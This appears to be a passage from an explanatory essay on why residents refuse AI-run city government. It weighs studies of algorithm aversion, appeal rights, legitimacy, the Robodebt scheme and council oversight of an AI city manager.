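In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) studied the choice of where to build wind turbines in Germany, a decision that affects particular places. Their 1,205 German respondents compared politicians deciding alone with politicians supported by AI. Politicians alone again had slightly more input legitimacy, but the study found no difference for the process or the results. Some versions also described the energy supply as a security threat, because the researchers expected that people might accept unusual methods in an emergency, but this made no significant difference.

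The experiment found no difference, but one may still exist. If half the respondents judged each arrangement, an experiment this size would usually detect an effect of about 0.16 or more, so any difference it missed was probably small. The answers are also older than the publication date suggests, because the journal received the first version of the article in January 2024.

Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. That figure would not have predicted their own results, in which politicians lost very little legitimacy when AI supported their decisions. Other studies they review disagree about combined decisions, so involving a human does not make AI equally acceptable everywhere. Nagtegaal (2021) found that people considered complex decisions fairer when humans and algorithms made them together than when either did so alone,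 while Newman and colleagues (2020) found that people rated human decisions higher.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if Kino Mail and Start changed the question about the city:

| Reason for refusing | If AI "advises" instead of "manages" | If residents can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief that AI does better | Refusal falls, because a person can reject bad advice | Refusal falls somewhat, because appeals correct individual mistakes |
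| Moral character of the decisions | Refusal falls sharply, because a person makes the moral judgement | Refusal falls only if a person hears the appeal |
| Loss of control and appeal | Refusal falls if residents can influence the person who decides | Refusal falls sharply |
| Lack of legitimacy | Refusal falls sharply if an elected official decides | Refusal hardly changes, because AI still governs |

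All four explanations predict that fewer people would refuse if the question said AI "advises", and the evidence strongly supports this. Sixteen times as many people chose a doctor advised by a computer as chose the computer alone, and AI suggestions did little harm to politicians' legitimacy. In the Russian surveys by VCIOM and by Sber and Rambler&Co, about four fifths of respondents accepted AI as a helper. But because all four explanations predict this, changing the wording would not show why people had refused.

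A more useful test of disbelief would be to show people better evidence of AI's performance. In the doctor experiment, clear figures raised acceptance of the computer from 7% to 72%, which suggests that disbelief could account for a large part of the 77%. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because even with those figures, 28% preferred a doctor whose success rate was 20 points lower, and nine in ten Europeans in IE University's survey preferred a human boss who makes mistakes to a flawless AI.

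If acceptance of AI depends mostly on whether a decision is moral, people should accept AI for technical tasks and reject it for moral ones. People are more willing to rely on an algorithm for guessing weights than for granting parole, which fits this prediction. The Higher School of Economics survey fits it less well, since 85% of Russians wanted a person to make final decisions on matters such as taxes, and applying tax rules usually takes little moral judgement.

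None of the experiments described here added a right of appeal, which would best distinguish a desire for control from a concern about legitimacy. The closest evidence, the follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, suggests that even limited control could have a large effect. In St Petersburg, 87% said people must be able to appeal against AI decisions. In the Sber survey, access to a live specialist was the most popular way to increase trust.

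But appeals suit only some of a city's decisions. A resident who is refused a permit can ask an official to look at the facts again. Appealing against a budget that closes a swimming pool to pay for a road is much harder, because the budget may contain no mistake, only a priority the resident does not share. A right of appeal would therefore probably reduce refusal of AI that handles individual cases more than refusal of AI with a mayor's powers. Legitimacy is the more convincing explanation for why people refuse AI with a mayor's powers.

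Kino Mail could test this cheaply by randomly giving each respondent one of four versions of the question. AI would either manage the city or advise the mayor, with or without a right of appeal. With 6,000 respondents, 1,500 per version, the survey could detect most differences of about four percentage points. The comparison would work even with an opt-in sample, because random assignment would give each version a similar mix of people, although the effects might be larger or smaller in the whole population.

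### Reasons to refuse a better AI

Dietvorst and colleagues could call their participants' choices errors because the participants wanted money and the model would have earned them more. Residents do not share a single goal, so their answers can't be judged the same way. Someone who refuses an AI-run city may understand that the roads would improve but care more about being able to remove whoever is in charge.

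Being able to vote a mayor out is useful even if residents never do it, because a mayor who wants to be re-elected has a reason to listen to them. An AI has no career to lose, and although residents could vote against the politicians who installed it, those politicians might have left office by the time any damage appeared, or might blame the program.

Another good reason to refuse is that a program can repeat the same error across a whole city. If an office received 10,000 valid benefit claims a year, its officials might wrongly reject 500 of them (5%) for various reasons. A program might wrongly reject only 300 (3%), but all from people with two part-time jobs, because it always miscalculates their income.

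If everyone who was refused applies again and a different official with the same 5% error rate decides, 25 of the 500 are refused a second time. The program gives all 300 the same wrong answer, so although it made fewer mistakes on the first attempt, it now leaves 12 times as many people unpaid. If officials with that error rate instead review the program's refusals, only 15 people remain unpaid, fewer than under either system alone. In this example, people have good reason to want the program only if they can appeal its decisions to a human.

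Australia's Robodebt scheme caused this kind of harm nationally. From 2015 to 2019, it calculated many welfare debts by assuming that people had earned their annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. It produced unlawful debts for hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had worked irregularly. The method was simple arithmetic, so a more capable AI might have noticed the problem. But elected ministers were responsible for the scheme throughout, and it took a court challenge to end it. The case supports the demand for appeals, but it also shows that the power to vote officials out can be slow to protect people.

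### The cost of refusing

People who refuse a better algorithm give up benefits. In the admissions experiment, the model would have earned participants 29% more than their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Bansak and colleagues (2018) estimated from past data that governments could raise refugees' employment by about 40% to 70% by using an algorithm to decide where they should live.

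The people who refuse may not be the ones who bear the consequences. A resident who waits for an ambulance or depends on a benefit payment has more to lose from a somewhat worse-run city than one with a car, savings and a private doctor. If 77% of residents prevented an AI from improving these services, the other 23% would miss out on the improvements too, as would some of the 77% who had not considered what they would lose.

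An elected council could partly make up for residents' inability to vote out an AI. Many American and Russian cities have had an appointed city manager, whom the council can dismiss but residents cannot. A council could keep similar power over an AI by setting its goals, publishing its results and switching it off if the results were poor. This would work only if the council could still run the city without the AI, and after ten years it might have no staff who knew how.

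Making AI an adviser avoids much of this difficulty, but it does not guarantee better decisions. Logg and colleagues compared forecasts by 301 ordinary participants and 70 American national security professionals on subjects including Brexit and cyber attacks. The professionals gave little weight to any advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the ordinary participants, who relied on it more. Experienced city officials might likewise ignore good advice from an AI that residents were paying for.
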